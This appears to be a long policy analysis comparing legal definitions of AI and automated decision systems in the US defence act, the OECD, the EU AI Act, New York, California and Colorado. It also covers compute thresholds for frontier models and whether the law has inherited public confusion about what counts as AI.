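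Seven examples help show where the families differ. The first two are a learned spam filter and a hand-written rule that sends every email containing "lottery winner" to the junk folder. The next two are the facial recognition camera outside the railway station and an ordinary security camera that only records. The last three are a factory robot with a fixed program, a chatbot, and a welfare office's spreadsheet that ranks benefit claims by adding up points for income, age and rent, using weights officials chose.

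### The US defence act

The John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019 has five paragraphs listing what the term "artificial intelligence" includes.

| Paragraph | Key words | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Performs tasks "without significant human oversight", or "can learn from experience" | A drone that copes with changing weather; a learned spam filter |
| 2 | Solves tasks "requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action" | Face recognition |
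| 3 | "Designed to think or act like a human" | A program modelled on human memory and attention |
| 4 | "A set of techniques, including machine learning", for approximating "a cognitive task" | The methods used to train a chatbot |
| 5 | "Designed to act rationally", including an "intelligent software agent or embodied robot" | A robot that plans its own route through a warehouse |

A system has to fit only one paragraph of the definition, so the broadest paragraph, probably the one on techniques, determines how far the definition extends. Sorting junk mail and assessing a benefit claim are cognitive tasks when a person does them, so even a hand-written rule or a points table could count as a technique for approximating a cognitive task. Dalton, in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, a chapter of the handbook, warns that the definition could cover conventional automation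 and ordinary software. He also points out that it does not specify how much human oversight is "significant".

Paragraphs 2 and 3 compare machines with humans directly, which makes the test unstable. Deep Blue's critics decided that chess didn't require human-like thought, and a lawyer could make the same argument about any task that a machine does by simple means. For example, if a fixed formula can score benefit claims, the lawyer could argue that scoring them never required human-like cognition. The AI effect can therefore change what a statute covers without any change to its text.

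The act names robots, but only as an example of systems that pursue goals by perceiving, planning and deciding. A robot arm that repeats the same weld does none of these. It could still qualify under paragraph 2, which covers "physical hardware" as well as software, if welding is a task that requires human-like physical action.

This breadth mattered less in the original act because Congress wrote the definition for a section about the Defense Department's own work on AI, where including too much mainly means a longer list of projects. In a law with fines, the same breadth could lead to penalties for people who had no idea they were using AI. Congress may not have considered the wording final, since the same section ordered the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition by August 2019 (Congressional Research Service, 2018).

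Federal agencies now use the five paragraphs with instructions from OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office. The memo excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", such as the hand-written spam rule, the benefits spreadsheet and the factory robot. It also rules out any minimum level of complexity, so a model with only three variables counts if it learned their weights from data.

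### The OECD's "AI system"

The OECD's 2019 definition describes an AI system as "a machine-based system" that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of "human-defined objectives" and with varying levels of autonomy. This definition is shorter and doesn't compare machines with people.

Each of these elements is easy to satisfy. "Machine-based" excludes a points table that officials apply on paper, but not the same table in a spreadsheet. Keeping junk out of an inbox is a "human-defined objective". Moving an email to another folder changes a virtual environment, and "varying levels" of autonomy sets no minimum. The wording does not require a system to learn from data. Taken literally, the definition covers the hand-written spam rule, and probably a thermostat that controls when the heating switches on.

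The U.S. Congress adopted similar wording in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and added that AI systems "perceive real and virtual environments", turn what they perceive into models, and use "model inference" to suggest information or actions. The hand-written spam rule builds no model, so a court that treated these steps as requirements would exclude it, while one that treated them only as description would include it.

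Combining definitions can make them broader without making them more precise. A U.S. Senate bill uses the 2020 act's definition of AI and adds all five paragraphs of the defence act's definition, so a system that failed one test could still qualify under the other.

The OECD revised its definition of AI in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. A system's objectives no longer have to be defined by humans and can be "explicit or implicit". The OECD also added "content" to the list of outputs, which already included predictions, recommendations and decisions. The new definition requires a system to infer, from the input it receives, how to generate those outputs.

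The first two changes make it easier to include chatbots. Nobody writes down a goal for each of a chatbot's replies, and an essay isn't obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. In the handbook's chapter on the OECD, Christine Custis notes that the objectives of AI agents may not always come from humans either, and thinks the new wording allows for this. The requirement to infer narrows the definition by excluding simple software. Together, the changes bring the definition closer to what people now call AI.

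### The EU's Article 3(1)

The EU AI Act uses the revised OECD wording with small changes. The European Commission divides the definition into seven elements.

| Element of Article 3(1) | What it means | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| "Machine-based" | Runs on hardware and software | Almost no software |
| "Varying levels of autonomy" | Can produce an output without a person controlling each step | Systems that people operate entirely by hand |
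| "May exhibit adaptiveness" | May go on learning while in use | Nothing, because it is optional |
| "Explicit or implicit objectives" | Has goals that developers wrote down, or that emerge from its data or behaviour | Very little |
| "Infers" how to generate outputs | Uses machine learning, or reasons from knowledge that experts encoded | Most ordinary software |
| "Predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Produces one of these, or something similar | Little |
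| "Can influence physical or virtual environments" | Affects objects or digital spaces | Little |

A hand-written rule for filtering spam could satisfy six of the seven elements. The seventh, inference, is the only one that separates AI from most other software, and the Commission calls it an "indispensable condition".

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, had no such requirement. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the proposal defined AI as software that could generate outputs for human-defined objectives and that developers had built with a technique listed in an annex. The Commission's annex included machine learning and systems based on logic or encoded knowledge, but also "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". A spreadsheet that forecasts next month's sales from a trend line uses a statistical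 approach, so it could have qualified as AI.

National governments and the European Parliament both changed the wording. By November 2021, the Council of the EU (2021) wanted to cover only systems that work out how to reach their objectives by "learning, reasoning or modelling", in order to keep traditional software out. Parliament's version, available from the policy database Digital Policy Alert, dropped the annex and added references to autonomy and implicit objectives. It didn't require inference, so it was still about as broad as the OECD's 2019 definition.

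The final text of the EU AI Act added inference to the definition of an AI system. Recital 12, an explanatory paragraph, states that the definition shouldn't cover systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons" to carry out operations automatically. The recital still mentions machine learning and encoded knowledge, but it no longer mentions statistical approaches in general.

The European Commission issued draft guidelines on the definition on 6 February 2025 and a final version that July. They describe four kinds of system that fall outside it:

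- Tools that speed up or approximate established methods of mathematical optimisation. One example predicts network traffic to share out a satellite's bandwidth, and is excluded even though it uses machine learning.
- Basic data processing, such as databases, standard spreadsheets and charts of past sales. Software that calculates statistics from opinion polls is also in this group.
- Classical heuristics, which are hand-written shortcuts for finding a good enough answer, such as the traditional chess program's method of scoring positions.
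- Simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's.

Some of these exclusions are hard to reconcile with the Act. For example, the guidelines exclude systems that use machine learning if a basic statistical rule would perform as well, but Article 3(1) contains no test of performance.

The treatment of regression could matter more, because logistic regression is a standard way to build credit scores. It can learn from past loans how much weight to give to income or missed payments. The guidelines mention "linear or logistic regression" as established methods, which can be read as excluding every system based on logistic regression or only tools that make the calculation faster. Only the first reading would exempt many credit scores from the Act's rules for high-risk AI, which cover AI that scores people's creditworthiness. The guidelines aren't binding,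 so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, although people wrote their rules. The reason seems to be that these programs combine rules to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down in advance. If a welfare office replaced its points table with a program that links several hundred rules about who qualifies, it would be hard to say at what point the program started to infer.

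OMB and the Commission therefore count different systems as AI. A simple model that learned from data counts as AI for US agencies but may not under the EU's guidelines. A diagnostic program that applies hand-written rules counts in the EU but seems to fall outside OMB's interpretation.

The 2026 Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), a law intended to simplify the EU's AI rules, didn't change Article 3(1). It changed one definition in Article 3, "safety component", and added two for small and medium-sized companies.

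### Automated decision systems

The Algorithmic Accountability Act defines the systems it covers by their role in decisions rather than by the technology they use. Members of Congress introduced it in 2019 and have reintroduced it several times, but Congress has never passed it. The 2019 bill defined an automated decision system as a computational process that makes a decision affecting consumers, or helps a person make one, and mentioned machine learning and statistics only as examples. The 2022 version covers any system, software or process whose computed result serves as a basis for a decision or judgment, except for passive infrastructure such as web hosting.

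The result need only be one basis for the decision, so an official who looks at a claimant's score, reads the file and then makes up her own mind is still using an automated decision system. The Canadian government's definition similarly covers "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision makers".

The Congressional Research Service describes bills of this kind as requiring impact assessments for automated decision systems "including but not limited to AI systems". This broader scope avoids most of the difficulties over learning and inference. The benefits spreadsheet qualifies because of how officials use it, whether they chose the weights themselves or a program learned them. Aspen Digital notes that such definitions needed no update after ChatGPT appeared.

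However, the wording has to be very broad to achieve this. A driver who follows a route planner is basing a decision on a computed result, and so is a cook who uses an app to convert ounces to grams. Coverage also depends on how people use a product. A chatbot that writes a birthday poem isn't an automated decision system, but it becomes one when a manager asks it which job applicants to interview. The company that built the chatbot may not know how its customers use it.

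### General-purpose and frontier models

Definitions in the fourth family apply to a *model*, the trained component inside a product. *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems. Models that developers use only for research before release don't count. A chatbot app is a general-purpose AI *system* because it is a product based on such a model.

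Neither "significant" nor "wide" has an obvious cut-off, so regulators also use numbers such as training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model.

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models | More than 10²³ operations, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | The model is probably a general-purpose one |
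| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | The Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | The model is a "frontier model" |

A common rule of thumb makes these numbers easier to interpret:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model and tokens are the pieces of words it trains on. A model with 300 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about

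6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10¹³⁺¹² = 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is nearly three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but about a quarter of the threshold for a frontier model in California's SB 53. The same model could therefore be subject to the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models and fall outside SB 53.

A compute threshold is useful because a company can estimate how much compute it will use before it starts training, and nobody has to define intelligence. Aspen Digital compares the EU's approach to the bloc's Digital Services Act, which identifies the largest online platforms as those with at least 45 million monthly users. Both thresholds are meant to pick out a small number of major companies.

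But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. A developer with better training methods can reach the same ability with fewer operations, and a small model that specialises in biology could be more dangerous than a huge one that only translates. The EU partly accounts for this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and letting a company argue that its model above the threshold poses no such risk. SB 53 has no similar exception for individual models, although a state agency must recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the definition.

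### Seven examples under the definitions

The table applies the literal wording of each definition. The EU column also considers recital 12 and the Commission's guidelines. The OECD column uses the 2019 wording because the EU's definition closely follows the OECD's revised wording.

| Example | US defence act | OECD, 2019 | EU AI Act | Algorithmic Accountability Act | General-purpose or frontier model |
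|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written spam rule | Doubtful | Yes | No | Doubtful | No |
| Learned spam filter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Ordinary security camera | No | No | No | No | No |
| Facial recognition camera | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people act on its matches | No |
| Factory robot with a fixed program | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| Spreadsheet that scores benefit claims | Doubtful | Yes | No | Yes | No |
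| Chatbot | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Only if someone uses it for a decision | Yes for the model inside it, if it is large enough |

The spam rule, the robot and the spreadsheet are doubtful under the defence act because they might qualify under its literal wording, but OMB's instructions exclude them for most federal agencies. The robot is also doubtful under the OECD's definition because it is unclear whether a machine that follows a fixed sequence makes any decisions. An engineer would probably say it doesn't, because its programmer made all the decisions in advance.

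It is doubtful whether the 2019 definition covers the chatbot, because the wording doesn't mention content. The Commission observes that a chatbot's text can technically be seen as a series of predictions, which would bring it within that definition. Still, it seems odd for legal coverage of the best-known AI product to depend on an argument about how it generates its next word.

The Algorithmic Accountability Act may not cover the two spam filters, because it isn't clear that moving an email counts as a "decision" under the Act. The Washington State bill that Winters quotes avoided this problem by explicitly excluding junk email filters.

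No definition covers the ordinary security camera, and general-purpose definitions cover only the chatbot's model. The most important disagreement is over the spreadsheet and the learned spam filter. The EU AI Act counts the spam filter as AI but not the spreadsheet, even though a mistake in the spreadsheet might leave someone unable to pay their rent, while a mistake by the filter might make them miss an email. The Algorithmic Accountability Act clearly covers the spreadsheet and may not cover the filter. If the aim is to protect people from bad official decisions, the EU's definition is *under-inclusive*, because it leaves out some of the software that makes them. It is also *over-inclusive*, because it covers harmless filters that the law wasn't meant to regulate.

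### How companion terms limit the law

Most laws don't impose duties on everything they define as AI, so over-inclusive definitions cause less trouble than they might seem to. A duty usually applies only if the system fits the definition, its use falls into a regulated category, and the law covers the organisation using or selling it. Terms such as "high-risk" and "consequential decision" define the regulated categories. Aspen Digital calls them companion terms and concludes that a law's reach often depends mainly on them.

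In the EU, the learned spam filter is an AI system, but spam filtering isn't on the Act's lists of banned or high-risk uses, so the filter's maker has essentially no duties beyond general ones, such as supporting staff in learning about AI. A chatbot's maker generally has to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. If an employer uses the same chatbot to rank job applicants, that use is high-risk and the requirements are much stricter.

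Under the Act, the facial recognition camera outside the railway station is a *remote biometric identification system*, because it identifies people "without their active involvement" by comparing them with a database. The station is a *publicly accessible space*, even if a private company owns it. If the camera finds matches without a significant delay, it operates in *real time*. The Act bans the police from using such systems in real time in publicly accessible spaces, except for a few purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner may use a similar matching technique, but it only checks one face against another, which is *biometric verification*, so the ban doesn't apply.

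Legislators can change a law's reach without changing its definition of AI, as they did in the 2026 Omnibus. AI in some products is high-risk if it is a safety component. The Omnibus clarified that AI used only for things like convenience or performance optimisation isn't a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A system that only makes a machine faster may therefore have escaped the high-risk rules, even though it is still AI. The Omnibus also expanded the list of banned uses to include AI that generates intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

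US agencies have a similar system. OMB's strictest requirements apply to "high-impact AI", whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes this as a single category for uses that need "heightened due diligence". The memo presumes that it includes:

- robot movements that could seriously injure someone
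- identifying people in public places by their faces or other physical features
- police tracking of vehicles over time in public spaces
- deciding who can receive government benefits.

Networks of cameras that read licence plates could fall into this category when federal agencies use them, though perhaps not if the plate-reading software follows only hand-written rules.

Companion terms can narrow a broad definition, but they can't add systems that it excludes. Benefits decisions are on both OMB's list and the EU's list of high-risk uses, but neither list covers the welfare office's spreadsheet, because it isn't AI under either set of rules. If the office replaced the spreadsheet with a model that learned the weights from past decisions, the stricter rules would probably apply, even if the model gave every claimant the same score as the spreadsheet did.

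The Algorithmic Accountability Act has the reverse problem. Its definition covers the spreadsheet, and the 2022 version focuses on "critical decisions" about matters such as jobs, credit, health care and housing, which leaves out route planners and kitchen apps. But it would impose duties only on large companies under the authority of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, so a government welfare office would be exempt however important its decisions were.

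Colorado tried to combine the two approaches. Its AI Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, used the revised OECD definition of AI and applied most of its duties to systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as employment, lending or essential government services. The act listed calculators, spreadsheets and spam filters among the technologies that generally aren't high-risk, unless they play such a part in a decision. That rule rightly classifies a spreadsheet by how people use it, but it applies only if the spreadsheet is an AI system. A spreadsheet that just adds up points that officials chose probably isn't an AI system, since it infers nothing.

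Some laws may not need to define AI. In the handbook's closing chapter, Nicholas Garcia points out that discrimination, unsafe products and invasions of privacy all existed before modern AI, and argues that legislators can often regulate the harm directly. That approach wouldn't work for a rule that requires developers to test the most capable models before release, because the rule has to identify those models. But it would work for the limit on licence-plate records that most people in the New Jersey poll wanted. A law requiring police to delete the records after six months would apply to every plate reader, and no court would have to decide whether the reader's software was AI.

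## Whether laws have inherited the public's confusion

In a 2021 survey, a third of Europeans picked calculators as an example of AI. A few years later, businesses complained that a draft rule in California could cover calculators too. It is tempting to conclude that legislators define AI badly because they share the public's confusion, but the same odd result can have different causes. The claim combines three others, each of which could be true without the rest:

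- Drafters took their wording from the way ordinary people use "AI".
- Laws leave out, or wrongly include, the same technologies as the public does.
- Public attention decided which technologies legislators defined.

### Where the wording came from

Drafters mostly copy definitions of AI from each other and from technical bodies. Aspen Digital interviewed legislative staff and found that they often reuse a definition whole, change it slightly or combine it with another, even when the laws have very different goals. For example, many executive orders under both Biden and Trump used Congress's 2020 adaptation of the OECD's wording.

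The wording of the US defence act's definition closely resembles a standard textbook's, although its mention of machines that "think or act like a human" makes it sound closest to everyday speech. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig sort definitions by whether they compare machines with humans or with an ideal of rationality, and by whether they concern thinking or behaviour. The act covers three of the four combinations, since it also mentions machines that "act rationally".

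Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, used the same four categories to compare AI researchers with policy documents. They illustrate them with these definitions:

| | Thinking | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with humans | Machines that imitate "human intelligence processes" (Deutsche Telekom) | Computers doing things that require intelligence when humans do them (Alan Turing Institute) |
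| Compared with an ideal | Programming that "learns and adapts" (Google) | Systems that analyse their environment and act to achieve goals (European Commission) |

In 2019 they surveyed 98 AI researchers, 18 of whom wrote a definition of AI. Of these definitions, 72% belonged in the bottom row. In a second survey, 86 researchers had to choose among examples of the four types, and 65% preferred one from the bottom row. The team then read 40 policy documents from governments, companies and non-profit groups. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions in the other 25, 57% compared AI with humans. The word "human" appeared in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of those the researchers wrote.

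The samples are small. If the policy documents contained about 25 definitions, the 22-percentage-point gap between 57% and the 35% of researchers who preferred a human comparison in the second survey has a margin of error about as large. The documents were guidelines rather than statutes, and some came from organisations with many AI researchers.

Even if the gap is real, it doesn't show that policymakers got the habit of comparing AI with humans from the public. Moreira and colleagues found that the typical lay definition was "a human-like computer capable of learning", but researchers made the comparison first. The 1955 proposal that gave the field its name described its problem as making machines behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. The public and policymakers could both have got the idea from researchers.

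Krafft and colleagues worried that defining AI by comparison with humans would draw regulators' attention to hypothetical machines and away from software already in use. That worry made more sense in 2019 than it does now, when the best-known AI product is a chatbot that converses like a person. They recommended the OECD's definition instead, and the EU and several American states have since adopted versions of it. There is therefore little sign that the wording of laws has been shaped by how the public uses the term.

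### New York's hiring law

To see whether laws make the same mistakes as the public, it helps to follow particular laws from their first drafts to their effects.

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that few people would think of when they hear "AI". Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use an *automated employment decision tool* to screen applicants or choose whom to promote to commission a yearly audit for race and gender bias, publish a summary and notify candidates. It covers tools derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), so its scope doesn't depend on what people think AI is.

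The restriction comes from another part of the definition. According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, the original proposal was meant to cover most such tools, but the final version applies only to those that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

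Suppose an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision, and an interview and work experience 30% each. The law covers the tool because its score counts more than either of the other criteria. If all three count equally, the law doesn't cover the same tool, with the same biases, unless the employer uses it to overrule people. Few applicants could find out which weighting an employer uses.

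For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). These counts don't show that the other employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, while others may not have heard of the law, decided that it didn't apply to them, or notified applicants by email. The study calls this *null compliance*, because an outsider can count the employers that visibly comply but can't tell how many of the rest should have. By early November 2024, Gerchick (2025) could find 44 public reports, covering 116 audits.

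A state audit in December 2025 found that enforcement was weak as well. When auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. According to DLA Piper, the department accepted most of the auditors' recommendations. But companies that publish an audit already acknowledge that the law applies to them, so better checking of those audits wouldn't show how many others had wrongly excluded themselves.

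The low numbers therefore have at least two causes. The definition lets employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and the regulator rarely checked. Neither resembles a mistake the public makes about AI. The city council set out to regulate software that works in the background, the kind people are least likely to recognise as AI.

### California's shrinking definition

California's rules on automated decisions became narrower with each draft. The state's privacy agency wrote them under a consumer privacy law.

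| Version | A technology counts if it |
|---|---|
| 2023 draft | Helps people make decisions "in whole or in part" |
| November 2024 draft | Replaces human decisions, or is a "key factor" in them |
| Final rules | Replaces human decisions, or substantially replaces them |

The first two rows follow an account in the National Law Review. In the final rules, "substantially replace" means that a business uses the output without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A company can therefore fall outside the rules by putting a qualified person in charge of each decision. The agency may have wanted this, but such involvement is hard to check from outside, as is the weight that a New York employer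 gives to a score.

The biggest change, in May 2025, narrowed the rules. The agency's staff estimated that 90% of the businesses covered by the previous draft would no longer have to comply, and that first-year costs would fall from $834 million to $143 million, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California regulator weakens AI rules* (2025). The board also dropped rules on behavioural advertising, which targets people based on their online activity.

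The new draft no longer mentioned AI, and the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* confirms that the agency deleted its definition of "artificial intelligence". One member of the public worried that companies would now escape the rules by claiming that their algorithms were "actually AI". The agency replied that the rules apply to any technology that processes personal information and replaces human decisions, including AI. The reply is convincing, because a rule that depends on what software does to people does not need a separate category for AI.

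The final rules also cover simple software in some cases. A credit score based on fixed rules can be covered if nobody properly reviews it, and so can a spreadsheet, as the National Law Review points out. The agency removed the word "AI" but didn't limit the rules to sophisticated technology. It narrowed them by requiring software to play a larger part in a decision.

### Colorado drops the word

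On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed a law that replaces the state's 2024 AI Act and avoids the term "artificial intelligence" entirely. It applies from 1 January 2027. The 2024 act was widely described as the first comprehensive AI law in the United States, but it never took effect. Legislators delayed it, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing among other things that the act would violate its freedom of speech by forcing it to redesign its model. The US Department of Justice sought to join the case, and a federal court suspended enforcement, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

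The replacement regulates *automated decision-making technology*, defined as technology that processes personal data and computes an output "used to make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person. Its main duties apply when the output materially influences a decision about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. Companies must tell people that they use such technology and, after an unfavourable decision, explain the technology's role and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

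Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lists software that doesn't count, including calculators, databases, spell-checkers and spam filters. It excludes spreadsheets only if they "require human analysis" and don't use machine learning, foundation models or large language models. So although the law never mentions AI, it sometimes matters whether software learned from data. Take a large lender that scores loan applications:

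| How the lender decides | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet adds up points that staff chose, and automatically rejects low scores | Covered | Probably covered |
| The same spreadsheet produces a score, and a loan officer analyses the whole application | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| A program that learned from past loans produces a score that affects the outcome, and a loan officer analyses the whole application | Not covered | Covered |

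In the third case, two laws treat the same practice very differently, even though both avoid defining AI and take effect on the same day.

Colorado's law treats chatbots in the opposite way from what we would expect if the public's idea of AI had shaped it. Americans most often think of chatbots first, yet the law excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid that use. A separate Colorado law deals with conversational AI.

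The scope could still change in practice. The state's attorney general published draft rules in October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for a narrower presumption about when software materially influences a decision.

### Similar gaps for different reasons

These laws leave out some technologies that the public tends not to recognize as AI. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, people were least likely to connect AI with recommendations, translation, web search and photo tagging. Colorado's law exempts product recommendations and search from its list of consequential decisions, and doesn't cover tools that a person uses solely to translate information. This overlap alone doesn't show that legislators also failed to recognize these technologies as AI.

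The drafting history suggests that the exclusions were deliberate. California's earlier draft covered behavioural advertising, so the board that removed it can't have overlooked it. Colorado's legislators named search and recommendations to exempt them. Presumably they either thought a poor film recommendation matters less than a rejected loan or gave way to companies that wanted to be exempt. Survey respondents who didn't tick Google Search, by contrast, mostly seem not to have known how it worked.

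People who call a calculator AI may be using the word loosely or may misunderstand the technology. But a law can also wrongly include calculators even when its drafters understand them. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that critics of California's draft thought it could cover calculators because its definition depended on how people used software.

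Confusion is better documented among the officials who apply laws. Krafft and colleagues cite earlier research, partly their own, in which city employees didn't consider licence-plate readers, or software that compares suspects' photographs, to be AI or machine learning. When they surveyed AI researchers, 80% agreed that plate readers are AI, and 74% said the same of the photo software. If a city orders its departments to list the AI they use, staff like these might leave out two police tools that most researchers would include.

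New York City faces the same risk. It relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). An agency may leave a tool out to hide it, or because its staff sincerely believe it isn't AI. A clear definition would help only if staff read it and applied it instead of their own.

### A frontier threshold that misses frontier models

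Laws meant for the most capable models can fail to cover some of them even when no one is confused about the word "AI". California's SB 53 calls a model a "frontier model" only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic (December 2026) reports that it used fewer than that for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. On those figures, a model can be among the most capable in the world and still fall outside SB 53's definition.

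The comparison depends on which training the law and the company each count. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. A company that reported only the original run would give a figure lower than the one the law requires. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall outside the definition if its figures include all of this training, but some might fall within it if the figures leave out the later training.

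SB 53 also regulates companies that have trained at least one frontier model, so Anthropic could still have duties under the law because of a larger model. But the duty to publish a report before releasing a new frontier model wouldn't apply to a model below the threshold. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower, so it would include any of these models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

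This gap is likely to grow if training methods keep improving. Suppose each year developers need only a third as much compute to reach a given level of ability. A model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 would take 10²⁶ in 2026 and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in 2027. Only the 2025 model would exceed California's threshold, though all three would be equally capable and could be equally dangerous.

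Hardly any members of the public have a view on how many operations make a model dangerous, so legislators can't have inherited this mistake from them. Legislators chose a number that was easy to measure and expected it to track a model's ability for longer than it did.

### What changed after ChatGPT

Public attention affected which technologies legislators defined. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the OECD added "content" to its list of AI outputs, and American states copied the new wording. Aspen Digital attributes several such changes to the cultural and political response to generative AI. Definitions of general-purpose and foundation models also spread through American bills and executive orders.

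Researchers at Stanford coined the term "foundation model" in 2021, and in November of that year the Council of the EU's draft of the AI Act included an article on general-purpose AI systems. ChatGPT, released a year later, probably made legislators treat the subject as urgent, but they could use categories that specialists had already developed.

The OECD's old wording didn't clearly cover chatbots, so responding wasn't a mistake either. Public attention would have distorted the law if legislators had regulated chatbots and neglected less visible systems. The evidence on whether this happened is mixed. New York passed its hiring law a year before ChatGPT appeared. California and Colorado wrote the final versions of their rules on automated decisions when chatbots were already widespread, and both removed the word "AI" even though people were hearing it more than ever.

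Attention may have more influence on which subjects get their own law. In 2026 Colorado also passed separate laws on conversational AI, on AI in health insurance decisions and on AI in psychotherapy. But the legislature shelved two surveillance bills despite public concern about police cameras. One would have stopped government bodies from accessing historical location records from licence-plate readers, and the other would have regulated police surveillance more broadly.

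### What a count of AI bills measures

Counts of AI bills combine very different laws, and they depend on a definition of AI as much as any poll does. Yet people often use them to show how strongly legislators have responded to public concern.

The AI laws from Colorado's 2026 session, for example, can be counted in several ways, none of them clearly wrong. A search of statutes for "artificial intelligence" would miss the state's main law on automated decisions, because that law avoids the term. The National Law Review includes that law and lists three others, for a total of four. The Colorado General Assembly puts bills on plate readers and police surveillance in the same official summary as its AI laws, so a researcher using that summary could reach a higher number.

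The stage a bill has reached also matters. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) notes that legislators around the country have introduced many bills but passed relatively few, most of them aimed at particular uses or industries, such as privacy, health care, journalism and entertainment. A bill that requires a label on a synthetic voice and one that requires safety tests for a frontier model each count as one bill, though they have almost nothing in common.

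If the number of bills that mention AI doubles in a year, legislators may have become more willing to regulate AI, or they may have begun to mention AI in bills they would previously have described as privacy or consumer protection bills. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would have to sort the bills by the duties they impose and report how many became law.

### Four other explanations

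If legislators didn't take their definitions from the public, something else must explain why so many of them work badly.

AI may have no natural boundary, so any definition will seem wrong in some cases. That would explain why experts and legislators struggle with the same borderline cases, such as a traditional chess program or a simple statistical model. But it can't explain why California's definition became narrower twice between 2023 and 2025, since the boundary hadn't become any clearer.

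Lobbying explains why California's privacy agency weakened its draft AI rules better than public confusion does. Businesses and their representatives wrote 90% of the comments on the draft before the agency held public sessions, according to Jefferson Public Radio. In February 2025 the state's chamber of commerce argued that the agency was exceeding its legal powers (CalChamber, 2025). In April board member Alastair Mactaggart warned that "we will be sued repeatedly and by many parties" (Bloomberg Law, *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure*, 2025). Later that month Governor Gavin Newsom sent a letter siding with the critics, and about a week later the board voted unanimously for the weaker version.

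That order of events doesn't prove that lobbying alone was responsible. The agency may really have exceeded its powers, and two leaders who favoured stronger consumer protection had recently left. Still, in each of these explanations, people understood what the definition covered and disagreed about whether it should cover it. Colorado looks similar. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change there to growing worry about over-regulation, including pressure from the Trump administration, which led to a bipartisan committee whose report recommended the new approach.

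Lawmakers could also copy a definition into a law it doesn't suit, for example by using the US defence act's broad wording in a law that imposes fines. Such mistakes have become harder to fix at the federal level because, since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Congress therefore has more reason to get the wording right at the start.

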